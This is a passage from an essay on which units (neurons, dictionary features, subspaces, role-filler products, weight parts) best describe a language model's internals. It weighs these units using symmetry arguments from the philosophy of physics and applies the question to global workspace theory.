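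In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about three quarters of them. This count uses only the decoders, so the result is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent.

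The table compares four types of dictionary with about 60 active features per token. Stable features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and unstable features in at most 5 per cent.

| Type of dictionary | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total strength | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK trained at several sparsity levels at once | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
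| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the dictionaries that explained more variance were less stable. However, removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Descriptions of unstable features also mentioned substrings, or pieces of words, more than three times as often as descriptions of stable features.

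Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart can represent any point in a plane using only nonnegative strengths. Turning all three by 60 degrees gives an equally good set, but the closest directions in the two sets have a cosine of only 0.5. Under the 0.7 rule, the two dictionaries would share no features, although both represent the same plane.

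They tested this explanation on artificial data made from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 directions almost perfectly from every random start, but features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features from one run spanned nearly the same region as those from another. The region's effective dimension was about 60 per cent of the residual stream's, so it is reproducible but far too large to be a single unit.

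To build a more stable dictionary, the same researchers pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly retrained them. The new dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary one. Retraining made some of its features less stable again, which suggests less stable directions help with reconstruction. Others have tied dictionary directions to examples from the data, or ordered the features so that the first ones must reconstruct the activations by themselves.

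Requiring features to recur across random starts is a stricter test than requiring them to be interpretable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred, but an automatic interpreter could still give them descriptions that scored well. A dictionary feature with a clear description may therefore reflect the input text rather than anything the model has learned.

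### Features that need a plane

Some features may not be single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and different dog breeds might be parts that never occur together. A feature that no rotation can split in either way is irreducible.

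The days of the week are their main example. If Monday is at (1, 0) on a circle and the other days follow at equal steps, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). The first coordinate alone cannot separate Tuesday from Sunday, and the two coordinates are not independent, because a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0. Rotating the axes changes which days share a coordinate but does not remove the dependence.

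Adding two days moves every point by two sevenths of a full turn, so that

(a, b) becomes (−0.22a − 0.97b, 0.97a − 0.22b)

This takes Monday to (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday. The formula is the same in every rotated pair of axes, because the order of turns within a plane doesn't matter. A network that added days this way would depend on the plane but not on any particular axes in it.

Engels and colleagues found such circles by grouping dictionary features with similar decoder directions. A sparse autoencoder tends to spread many features around a circle because this lowers its sparsity penalty. On a circle of radius 1, representing a day with one feature that points straight at it gives a penalty of λ, while using two perpendicular features can give a penalty of up to 1.41λ. The team found circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in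 Mistral 7B.

They then gave the models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers moved the representation of the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. GPT-2 answered only 8 correctly even though it has a weekday circle, so having a circle doesn't prove that a model can calculate with it.

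Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar curves for temperature, age and colour in Llama 3.1 8B. A dictionary can represent a curve with a few features that span its plane and are active together, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. The dictionaries they examined mixed the two, with redundant features that were selective to different degrees. They argue that this explains some of the instability between runs and why steering with one feature often fails, since it can push the activation vector off the curve.

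Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, challenge the idea that the weekday circle is continuous. They moved the weekday representation around the circle at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's predictions barely changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly in between. The model was least sensitive to small changes along seven spokes running from the centre through the days.

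Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that fall between two days. They reproduced the finding by Engels and colleagues that "very early on Monday" shifts the representation towards Sunday. However, stating the hour shifted it by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" had a similar effect. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a change of the same size outside the plane shifted it by one to two hours. When prompts expressed uncertainty between two days, the representation moved towards the centre along one spoke.

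In the outcome sense, the weekday plane has seven special directions, and no pair of perpendicular axes can represent them all. The evidence is weaker than the pattern suggests, because much of it came from changes in the scores of the weekday names themselves. Days are also discrete, so the result may not carry over to continuous concepts such as colour or temperature.

### Finding subspaces by intervention

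*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which starts from a hypothesis about what the network computes, whereas dictionaries and circles start from the shape of the activations. The method tests whether some subspace acts as a particular variable in an algorithm, such as whether two inputs are equal.

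The researcher runs the network on two inputs and swaps part of the activation vector from one run into the other. If the swapped part carries the variable, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. The variable may lie at an angle to the axes, so gradient descent searches for a rotation that places it in a few coordinates. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, which is 1 when every swap has the predicted effect. In the original method, the researcher had to set the size of the subspace by hand, but the version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it.

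The original study found subspaces with perfect scores for equality and for lexical entailment, the relation between words such as "dog" and "animal". But the entailment subspace was made up of smaller representations of the individual words, so a perfect score does not show that a subspace is the smallest unit.

A more serious problem is that swapping can change the output through a pathway the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows this with a network of three hidden units. In a version with simple numbers, an input x gives the activations (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The second unit is always zero in normal use, and the first has no effect on the output. For x = 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For x = 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5.

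Swapping only the part along (0.71, 0.71, 0) from the second run into the first changes the activations to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had carried the input's value. But the network computes its answer through the third unit, which the swap leaves unchanged. The output changes because the difference in the first unit activates the second, which is otherwise dormant.

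Swapping both units completely gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so the effect disappears. It is therefore useful to compare the effect of swapping the subspace with that of swapping the whole layer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from GPT-2 where the model must work out which of two people receives something. Swapping one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while swapping the whole layer increased it by 8 per cent. Checking whether the edited vector is unusually large would not reveal the problem, because swapping along a direction never changes the vector by more than swapping all of it. In the toy network, the change has length 2.83 for the direction and 5.66 for the whole vector.

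Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. The weekday experiment looks less vulnerable, since intervening on the plane had no more effect than intervening on the whole activation vector in the early layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out another limitation of interventions. After researchers disable an attention head, later parts of the network can partly compensate, so the measured effect also depends on the rest of the network.

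### Products of roles and fillers

If a network represented a sentence as the sum of its words' directions, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* proposes that networks avoid this by multiplying a vector for each word, the filler, by a vector for its position, the role:

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + ...) + b

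The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other to get a table of numbers. The matrix W and the constants b turn the sum of these tables into the activation vector h.

Let the filler for cats be (1, 2) and the filler for dogs (3, 1). Let the role of subject be (1, 1) and the role of object (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences give:

Cats chase dogs: first row (4, −2), second row (3, 1)

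Dogs chase cats: first row (4, 2), second row (3, −1)

Averaging the two columns recovers the subject, which is (1, 2) for the first sentence and (3, 1) for the second. Adding the fillers alone would give (4, 3) for both.

The researchers trained this formula to imitate the representations of several small networks and seven large language models. Replacing the original representations with the formula's output changed the models' behaviour little. The researchers could also edit a representation so that a model treated "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as if the lawyer were the clever one. A dictionary could distinguish such roles with separate features for cats as subject and cats as object, but it would need a feature for every combination. The formula also worked for combinations it had not seen in training, such as "scientist" as a subject, which suggests that the models combine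 roles and fillers systematically.

The network does not determine the individual filler and role vectors. Doubling every filler and halving every role leaves each product unchanged, and adjusting W can compensate for any other invertible change to either set. The researchers also have to specify the possible roles before they fit the formula. They can then use the data to test whether the representations of all the combinations follow the pattern.

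*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) provides some evidence against such products in one part of the network. It tested a small subspace of the residual stream whose contents a model can put into words, and found no sign that models use it to assign fillers to roles. However, steering along the same directions changed two of the three models' output about roles. Earlier work had recovered information about roles from the full stream, so models may keep it outside this subspace.

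### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead of the activations. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices and looks for a sum in which each input needs only a few of them. These parts have to add up to the network's weights, whereas a sparse autoencoder always leaves some of the activations unexplained. An MLP can be split into one part per neuron, consisting of the neuron's key and value vectors, but a part can also combine several neurons or include only some of what one neuron does.

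Different sets of parts can add up to the same weights. The identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, can be split into one part that keeps the first coordinate and one that keeps the second. It can also be split into one part that keeps only the component along (0.6, 0.8) and one that keeps only the component along (−0.8, 0.6). The input (3, 4) lies entirely along (0.6, 0.8), so the second split needs only one part for it, while the coordinate split needs both. For inputs along the coordinate axes, the coordinate split would be simpler. Which split is simpler therefore depends on the inputs as well as the weights, and on how the researcher measures simplicity.

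### What the network fixes under each method

| Unit | What the network fixes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | The neurons' directions, apart from exceptions such as neurons whose effects cancel | Order and scale |
| Dictionary feature | Some directions, which recur in almost every run | Dictionary size, sparsity rule and random start |
| Plane of a multidimensional feature | The plane and the arrangement of points in it | The axes inside the plane, and how to group dictionary features into planes |
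| Subspace found by intervention | How the output responds to each swap | The proposed algorithm, the size of the subspace, and whether the network normally uses the pathway |
| Product of role and filler | The representation of each combination | The list of roles, and the separate role and filler vectors |
| Part of the weights | The sum of all the parts | The inputs to test and the measure of simplicity |

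## What would make one choice of unit objective?

Every method in the last section required the researcher to choose something, such as the size of a dictionary or the list of roles. A choice of unit would be objective if the network determined it instead. The rotation argument seems to offer a way to tell whether it does, because it rules out residual coordinates without relying on what anyone can interpret. But the argument rests on the unstated assumption that coordinates that change under a symmetry aren't real parts of the network. Philosophers of physics have long debated the same assumption, often using positions and speeds in space as their example.

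### Absolute position in space

Isaac Newton believed that every object has an absolute position in space, in addition to its distances from other objects. Suppose a few particles move according to Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, and imagine a second system exactly like the first except that every particle is always three feet further to the right. The laws constrain only the particles' masses, accelerations and distances from one another, which are the same in both systems, so the second system also obeys the laws. The shift is therefore a symmetry of the laws. It changes every particle's absolute position but not the distances between particles.

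Many philosophers infer from such cases that a feature is not real if it varies under the symmetries of the complete laws of motion for our world, as Dasgupta (2016) explains in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)*. Simon Saunders has called a version of this the invariance principle. The mathematician Hermann Weyl had already linked symmetry to objectivity in 1952, with the slogan "objectivity means invariance".

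The inference is not logically valid, since one can believe in both Newton's laws and absolute position without contradiction. Dasgupta therefore asks what justifies it, and rejects two possible answers before giving his own. The more common of the two is that the varying feature is redundant. Ismael's *Symmetry and Superfluous Structure*, for example, defines superfluous structure as structure that plays no role in supporting a theory's dynamical behaviour. But Dasgupta points out that a particle's absolute velocity now helps to determine its absolute velocity later, so it does have an effect. Baker (2022), in *The Epiphenomena Argument for Symmetry-to-Reality Inference*, avoids this problem by testing only whether a quantity affects how the invariant ones evolve. Varying quantities do not, and he considers it a serious fault in a theory to include them.

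The other answer would rely on Weyl's link between invariance and objectivity, on which "objective" means the same from every perspective. Dasgupta objects that acceleration isn't objective in this sense, because two observers who accelerate relative to each other disagree about it. Yet Newton's mechanics gives us good reason to think acceleration is real, since water climbs the sides of a spinning bucket.

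Dasgupta's own answer is that the varying features are undetectable. Suppose a device displays "at rest" when presented with a body at rest. In a world that differs only in that everything moves north 5 miles per hour faster, the device's parts have the same relative positions, so the screen still displays "at rest", although the body is moving. The laws hold in both worlds, so no device that obeys them could measure absolute velocity. Other things being equal, we should prefer theories without undetectable structure.

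Newton's bucket argument required absolute acceleration, and he knew of no theory that kept it without absolute velocity, so Dasgupta thinks it was rational for him to believe in both. Møller-Nielsen (2016) argues in *Invariance, Interpretation, and Motivation* that if a quantity varies under a symmetry, we have a motive to avoid commitment to it, but this does not by itself entitle us to read the theory as doing without that quantity.

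### A neuron that measures a coordinate

Dasgupta's device has an equivalent inside a transformer. Suppose a neuron has the key vector (1, 0), so its input is the first residual coordinate. When the stream is (3, 4), the neuron receives 3. In the rotated axes used earlier, the stream is (5, 0) and the key vector is (0.6, −0.8), so the neuron still receives 5 × 0.6 = 3. The first coordinate changes from 3 to 5, but the neuron that seems to measure it receives the same input in both versions of the network. The same is true of every other neuron, attention head and output score.

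We also have the alternative description that Newton lacked. It treats the residual stream as a space with lengths and angles but no axes, and it keeps everything the network's function depends on. The inference therefore applies to residual coordinates, which fail the test that lengths, angles and subspaces pass.

Editing one coordinate can change the output, but a researcher can make the same edit in the rotated network, where the edited direction does not lie along an axis. For example, setting the first coordinate of (3, 4) to zero removes that neuron's input. In the rotated network, removing the stream's component along (0.6, −0.8) has exactly the same effect.

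Neurons pass the test as an unordered set. Ismael and van Fraassen, in *Symmetry as a guide to superfluous theoretical structure*, consider a world containing just one red object and one black one. We can call the red one a and the black one b, or the reverse, and they treat these as two descriptions of one world that differ only in an arbitrary labelling. Swapping the labels leaves the objects unchanged, just as renumbering neurons leaves each one with the same key and value vectors. Saunders (2003), in *Physics and Leibniz's Principles*, similarly argues that symmetry under reordering poses no special problem for the notion of an object.

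A ReLU neuron's scale is arbitrary, because multiplying its activation by a positive constant and dividing its output weights by the same constant leaves the network's function unchanged. "Neuron A is more active than neuron B" is therefore not a fact about that function. "Neuron A is twice as active on this sentence as on that one" is, because rescaling changes both activations by the same factor. Rescaling also doesn't change the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream.

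### What a symmetry has to preserve

A change can preserve the laws without being of the relevant kind. Dasgupta describes a transformation that swaps a system of one particle at rest with a system of ten moving particles and leaves everything else unchanged. Both systems obey Newton's laws, so the swap preserves them, but we can tell one particle from ten. Ismael and van Fraassen point out that if every law-preserving change counted, there would be only one physically possible world. They therefore consider only changes that also preserve everything observers can perceive.

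For a network, we have to decide what plays the role of perception. If only the output must stay the same, even the number of neurons is arbitrary, because we can replace any neuron with two copies that each have half its value vector. If every neuron's activation must also stay the same, neurons pass the test automatically, because we built them into it. Read and Møller-Nielsen raise a related concern in *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries*. They argue that on any account that relies on observation, symmetry becomes redundant as a tool for deciding what is real.

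The case for neurons can avoid circularity. In tanh networks without redundant neurons, the input-output function alone determines the neurons up to order and sign, as Sussmann proved for one hidden layer. ReLU and GeLU networks have more exceptions, so the status of neurons depends partly on treating the architecture as part of the network.

The range of inputs considered also matters. Ismael and van Fraassen say we shouldn't treat a rotating empty bucket and a stationary one as the same situation, even though they look the same, because water in them would reveal the difference. They consider potential effects, meaning effects in any circumstance the laws allow. Similarly, a neuron that is inactive on all of a researcher's test sentences might still activate on an unusual input.

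### The objection that only one set of weights exists

A trained network and its rotated version have different weights, but it isn't obvious why the rotated weights should make the original ones unreal. Ismael and van Fraassen distinguish symmetries of a world, which map that world to itself, from symmetries of a theory, which map the worlds its laws allow to one another. Rotating the stream together with the weights is like a symmetry of a theory. A change is a symmetry of the network itself only if it leaves the network's weights as they were, as when two exact duplicate neurons trade places.

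The reply is that both sets of weights describe the same network. Jacobs (2021), in *Invariance or equivalence*, separates the claim that symmetry-related models represent the same state of affairs from the claim that quantities that vary between them aren't real. For neural networks, whether the first claim holds depends on what we mean by "the network". If we mean the function along with the computations of the neurons and heads, coordinate 17 is a label, like a line of longitude. If we mean the stored file, coordinate 17 is a column of numbers, which matters to an engineer who wants to round the file to 4 bits. Interpretability researchers usually want to know what a network computes, so they need the first meaning.

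A researcher can still open the file and read the coordinate, whereas no one in Newton's universe can measure absolute position. But the reading is relative to the file. In an example from Ismael and van Fraassen, a ship's navigator correctly records an iceberg ten miles to the north-east, but the record locates the iceberg only relative to the ship.

Earman's *Evaluating the Symmetry to Reality Inference* is more sceptical of the inference and accepts it only for gauge symmetries. The best-known example involves the potentials that physicists use to calculate electric and magnetic fields. We can alter the potentials using an arbitrary function that is zero until noon and non-zero afterwards, and the fields do not change. If the potentials were real, the state of the world before noon would not determine its state after noon. Treating the potentials as mere description avoids this failure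 of determinism.

Shifts in position don't threaten determinism in this way, so Earman sees no comparable reason to apply the inference to them. He also thinks the inference has strange results. For instance, if the fundamental laws worked equally well in reverse, there would be no fact about whether the Second World War came before the Korean War.

The residual stream would not meet Earman's condition, because the weights and the stream's current state determine its next state in any fixed set of axes. But the case against residual coordinates is more direct than the case against absolute position, because Elhage and colleagues rotated a real model and found that it worked almost equally well, while nobody can shift the whole universe.

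### The objection that training prefers some axes

The starting weights usually come from a distribution that favours no axes, but a trained model's residual stream has outliers in particular coordinates. So training can make an axis special even if the function doesn't require it. This is consistent with the symmetry, since, as Weyl observed, phenomena lack the full symmetry of the laws of nature because much of what happens is contingent. For example, a chair has a front and a back, although the laws of physics are the same in every direction.

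Dasgupta's first premise is that the laws are complete, but what counts as complete depends on what we are studying. If we are studying the finished network, the equations that take an input to an output are complete, and rotation is a symmetry. If we are also studying its training, Adam's update rule is one of the laws, and rotation is no longer a symmetry, though reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs still are. Under these laws, residual coordinates, like neurons, pass the test as an unordered set.

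The objection is therefore correct about training, and it matters to anyone who plans to continue training a model with Adam. It gives much weaker support for treating residual coordinates as units of the finished network. Apart from the outliers, the main evidence for doing so is the small advantage that de Varda and colleagues found for the original axes over rotated ones.

### Four other standards

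Symmetry can rule out some candidate units but can't determine which of the rest to use. A random direction in the residual stream also keeps its angles to all other directions when the whole stream is rotated, yet there is usually no reason to call it a unit. Researchers therefore rely on other standards too.

One standard is a unit's causal role, tested by intervention. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from causal relevance, which only requires that changing a unit changes the behaviour. In their example, suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its singing, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Part of the immediate disruption must therefore come from the shock to other circuits. To establish a causal role, a researcher has to propose an operation that the unit performs and predict what an intervention should change and what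 it should leave unchanged.

Another criterion is whether the same units recur across networks. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by stitching, which joins the early layers of one trained image network to the later layers of another through a small connecting layer. When the connecting layer could only reorder and rescale neurons, accuracy fell by less than about 10 per cent at most layers. An unrestricted linear connection did clearly better, so the neurons of the two networks corresponded only in part. Recurrence helps to rule out accidents of a single training run. But networks trained with the same optimiser may share its side effects, and a unit that occurs in only one network may still be important to how that network functions.

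Researchers can also ask whether a unit matches a meaningful property. This test requires a list of properties, and a network may use some that nobody has named. A match also doesn't show that the network uses information about that property. Hu and colleagues note that researchers can decode the category of an object a person is looking at from much of the visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how the person will categorise it.

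By the remaining standard, economy of description, the best units are those that give the shortest account of what the network does. A transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, for example, describes the layer's activity on each token with a small number of its 262,000 features, while the layer itself has 10,240 neurons. But each feature needs an encoder and a decoder vector with 2,560 entries each, or about 1.3 billion numbers across all features. The layer's own gate, up and value vectors take up only 79 million. The transcoder is more economical than the neurons if we count only the activity on each token, but much less economical if we also count its vectors.

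A more economical description of a model can use structure that symmetry rules out. Virtual weights, which connect neurons in different layers, would let us describe a model's neurons without any residual stream coordinates. A model the size of GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons and a 768-dimensional residual stream, has about 623 million of these weights. The neurons' key and value vectors need only 57 million numbers, even though their coordinates are arbitrary.

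The table compares the four candidate units on all five standards.

| Standard | Residual coordinate | Neuron | Feature direction | Subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged by symmetries | No, unless the training rule counts as one of the laws | Yes, apart from order, scale and some exceptions | Yes, but so is a random direction | Yes, but not the axes inside it |
| Causal role under intervention | Weak: circuits need about 100 times as many units as with neurons | Good for some behaviours, where about 200 neurons are enough | Often good, but steering along one direction can fail | Good for weekdays, but a swap can use a pathway that is normally dormant |
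| Recurrence across networks | Barely above chance | A minority, and a smaller share in larger models | Mixed: some directions recur in almost every dictionary, others in almost none | Sometimes better than for single directions, but partly untested across networks |
| Match with a meaningful property | Slightly better than random axes | Often clear at high activations, less so at lower ones | Usually the clearest, though descriptions can also fit an untrained network | Good for cyclic properties such as weekdays |
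| Economy of description | Convenient for storage, poor for explaining behaviour | Needs no dictionary, but may need several neurons for one phrase | Few active at once, but needs a long dictionary | One plane can replace many features, but someone has to find it |

Most of the evidence that feature directions and subspaces recur comes from dictionaries trained several times on the same network. It therefore tests the search method more than the network, and it isn't directly comparable with the evidence for neurons.

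Many disagreements between the standards arise because symmetry tests whether a unit is well defined, while most of the others test whether it is useful. Take the two gated neurons from earlier, whose layer represents one feature along (0.6, 0.8) and another along (−0.8, 0.6). At strength 5, the first feature produces the activations (3, 4). Switching off the first neuron leaves (0, 4), which reduces the first feature to 3.2 and makes the second appear to be present at strength 2.4. Removing the first feature's direction instead eliminates that feature without affecting the second.

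Causal role and meaning therefore both favour the features in this example. So does economy, if only one feature is active at a time, because the feature's name and strength then replace two activations. If another network had the same features at a different angle to its neurons, recurrence would favour them as well. The symmetry standard doesn't conflict with this, because it correctly implies that the layer's two neurons are well defined but doesn't require the features to lie along them.

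### One right unit, or several?

Some researchers think one kind of unit is correct and the others approximate it. Godfrey and colleagues speculate that the symmetries of ReLU might justify the common focus on single neurons, though only in layers that have such a nonlinearity. Supporters of sparse dictionaries can hold that a network has a definite list of features, which current methods recover imperfectly. The directions that recur in almost every run support this view. Features that split or merge when the dictionary changes size are harder to reconcile with it, because nothing in the network then seems to determine how long the list should be.

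John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2022 essay that neither neurons nor directions are likely to be the right units. He proposed looking for structure that doesn't depend on any choice of coordinates, including nonlinear ones. For example, we could describe the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, and its angle, about 53 degrees, and rewrite the next layer to take these two numbers as input. ReLU singles out one basis among the linear ones, but no single coordinate system once nonlinear ones are allowed. Nonlinear changes of coordinates don't preserve directions or the angles between them either.

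Loss of information survives a change of coordinates. ReLU maps both (1, −1) and (1, −2) to (1, 0), and no new coordinates for the output can separate them again. This might help to identify what a layer ignores. But the freedom that Wentworth allows also removes a lot of structure that researchers care about. If a layer loses no information, we can describe each output by the input that produced it. In those coordinates the layer is the identity function, because its computation is now part of the choice of coordinates. Allowing only rotations avoids this, but that restriction needs a justification, presumably based on the network's architecture.

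On another view, different units are right at different levels. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis that evidence can overturn. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, while the components implementing it changed. They also describe an experiment on mice planning a movement. When researchers briefly silenced a motor area in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but it did not when they silenced both sides. The two sides are connected modules that can apparently restore each other's activity, which a list of selective neurons would not reveal.

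The levels view is hard to refute unless the levels constrain one another. If a feature and a group of neurons describe the same computation at different levels, the neurons should account for what the feature does. Shabalin and Piotrowski's "red" feature partly meets this requirement, because a weighted sum of a few neurons' value vectors came close to the feature's decoder direction.

The third view is that the right unit depends on what the investigator wants to know. Ismael and van Fraassen say that whether structure is superfluous depends on our interests. A part of a sowing machine may be dispensable for sowing but important to a collector of antiques. They add that if two parts can each do the other's job, a machine may work without either one but not without both. Similarly, when later components of a neural network compensate for one that researchers have disabled, the disabled part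 can look superfluous in a test that removes one unit at a time.

Neuroscientists face a similar choice. In the early twentieth century, Santiago Ramón y Cajal established the neuron doctrine, which holds that individual neurons are the brain's basic functional units. Rosa Cao argues in *Signaling in the Brain* (2014) that if the brain's function is to process signals that carry information, its functional units are whatever sends and receives those signals. Neurons are the default candidate, with their electrical pulses as the signals. But synapses, the junctions between neurons, fit the picture of pulses as signals better, and glia, brain cells other than neurons, may also send signals.

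Cao's question, applied to a transformer, separates senders and receivers from messages and channels, which the debate about units often mixes together. Neurons and attention heads read from the residual stream and write to it, so both could be senders and receivers. A feature direction is more like the content of a message, and the stream is the channel that carries it. Two people could therefore choose different units without disagreeing about the network, if one wants to know which parts do the processing and the other wants to know what information those parts pass on.

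Choosing units to suit a purpose doesn't make the choice arbitrary, because the purpose determines only which standard to apply, and the network determines which units meet it. For example, researchers who want the smallest set of units that preserves subject-verb agreement have to measure how many neurons or features that takes. They can get the answer wrong, as the early comparisons that used MLP outputs in place of neurons did. Some results also hold for many purposes. Residual coordinates do poorly for almost everything except storing, compressing and training a model.

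The evidence fits the second and third views better than the first. The second and third are compatible, since a researcher's purpose may determine which level to study. The view that there is one right unit would become more plausible if a single set of units recurred in separately trained networks, let researchers accurately predict the effects of interventions, and stayed the same when researchers changed the settings of the method used to find it. Neurons that recur across models come closest so far, but they are a minority of neurons, and their share shrinks as models grow.

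## How many specialists does a network contain?

The choice of unit seems to matter a great deal for some purposes, such as applying global workspace theory to a neural network. The theory explains consciousness by describing the mind as a collection of specialists that share information, so anyone who applies it to a network has to say what the specialists are and, at least roughly, how many there are.

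### What the theory requires

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, summarise it and the version for the brain that they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. The brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work fast, in parallel and largely in isolation. The workspace connects them by selecting one piece of information and broadcasting it to all of them, so that any processor can use it. Recognising a face and keeping one's balance don't need the workspace. But telling a friend whose face it was requires the result of one process to reach others, including those that produce speech.

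The workspace has little room, so the specialists' results compete for it. When a stimulus is strong enough to enter, the brain activity it causes suddenly grows and spreads. Dehaene and Naccache call this ignition. A weaker stimulus causes only a brief wave of activity in the specialised areas.

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues turned this theory and several others into a list of indicators for judging AI systems. The first workspace indicator is having multiple specialised systems, or modules, that can operate in parallel. The others are a workspace of limited capacity, broadcast to all modules, and attention that depends on the workspace's current state. In their part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026) change the first indicator to "multiple specialised modular subsystems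 capable of sophisticated internal computational work that operate in parallel".

The condition is easiest to apply to systems built from separate parts. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) that if the theory is true, language agents could easily be made conscious, if they are not conscious already. A language agent is a program that combines a language model with other components, such as a long-term memory and a planner. These components are its specialists, so one can count them by reading the design. However, several components may call the same language model with different prompts, which arguably makes them less separate than they look in a diagram. Nobody designed separate specialists inside the language model itself, so they can't be counted this way.

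### One model, several counts

Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Arora and colleagues searched for circuits, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 entries. Each layer has 32 attention heads and 14,336 neurons.

| Unit | Count in Llama 3.1 8B | What could change the count |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | Grouping the heads that share keys and values, which gives 256 |
| MLP neuron | 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 | Treating the two signs of each activation separately, which gives 917,504 |
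| Residual coordinate | 4,096 | Rewriting the network with a wider stream |
| Dictionary feature | 1,048,576 with 32,768 per layer, or 4,194,304 with 131,072 per layer | The analyst's choice of dictionary size |
| Subspace | No definite number | How the analyst divides the space |

The number of residual coordinates is the width of the channel between layers, not a count of specialists, because a coordinate does no processing of its own. With 64 layers and the same stream, the model would have twice as many heads and neurons but still 4,096 coordinates. The same function can also run in a wider stream, or in a rotated one with entirely different coordinates.

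Counting the features in a dictionary has a different problem, because the analyst chooses the dictionary's size before training. Counting only the features that recur between runs doesn't remove this dependence, because in Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders the number of recurring features kept rising with dictionary size. Sparse autoencoder features are also the wrong kind of thing to count. They are directions that parts of the network write and read, such as a direction for French text, rather than the parts themselves. Transcoder features are better candidates, since each has an encoder and a decoder and so computes something, but the analyst still chooses how many there are.

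That leaves heads and neurons. The architecture picks out heads as blocks and neurons individually. Both have definite counts, apart from redundant units, but there are 448 times as many neurons as heads. The theory doesn't specify which count to use, and adding them would mix parts that move information between tokens with parts that transform it at one token.

Each unit also runs at every token position, so Llama 3.1 8B computes about 459 million neuron activations for a 1,000-token prompt. Arora and colleagues counted each position separately, which makes sense for describing one computation. But a specialist in the theory is a lasting part of the system, so it should count once no matter how often it runs.

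### Is any number above one enough?

One reply is that the exact count doesn't matter, because the indicator only requires "multiple" specialists, and the model meets that requirement whether the count is 1,024 or 458,752.

This makes the condition very easy to meet. The two-neuron MLP from the introduction has two parts that respond to different inputs at the same time, and almost any neural network would too, so meeting the condition is hardly evidence of anything.

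Two of the other three indicators also depend on what the specialists are, so a defender of the reply can't simply rely on those three to distinguish between networks. Global broadcast means that information reaches all the specialists, so we need to know which parts of the network they are. Whether the workspace has limited capacity depends on how much the specialists could contribute to it. Suppose a workspace can hold 25 items. If the specialists are the 14,336 neurons in a layer, it can take contributions from only a tiny fraction of them. If there are five specialists that each offer one result at a time, all the results fit and the specialists don't need to compete.

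The count also depends on the requirement that specialists work in parallel. A transformer processes each token one layer at a time, so only 14,336 of the 458,752 neurons, or 32 of the 1,024 heads, can work on the same token at the same moment. Two larger circuits could still run side by side, each with some neurons in every layer from 5 to 15. "Parallel" therefore describes groups of units that span several layers better than it describes all the individual units in the model.

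### Drawing the groups

A single neuron, with or without a gate, hardly seems to do "sophisticated internal computational work". An attention head does more, since it determines which positions to read, but recognising a face or parsing a sentence takes many heads and neurons together. If specialists are groups of units, the number of neurons is only an upper limit on the number of non-overlapping groups.

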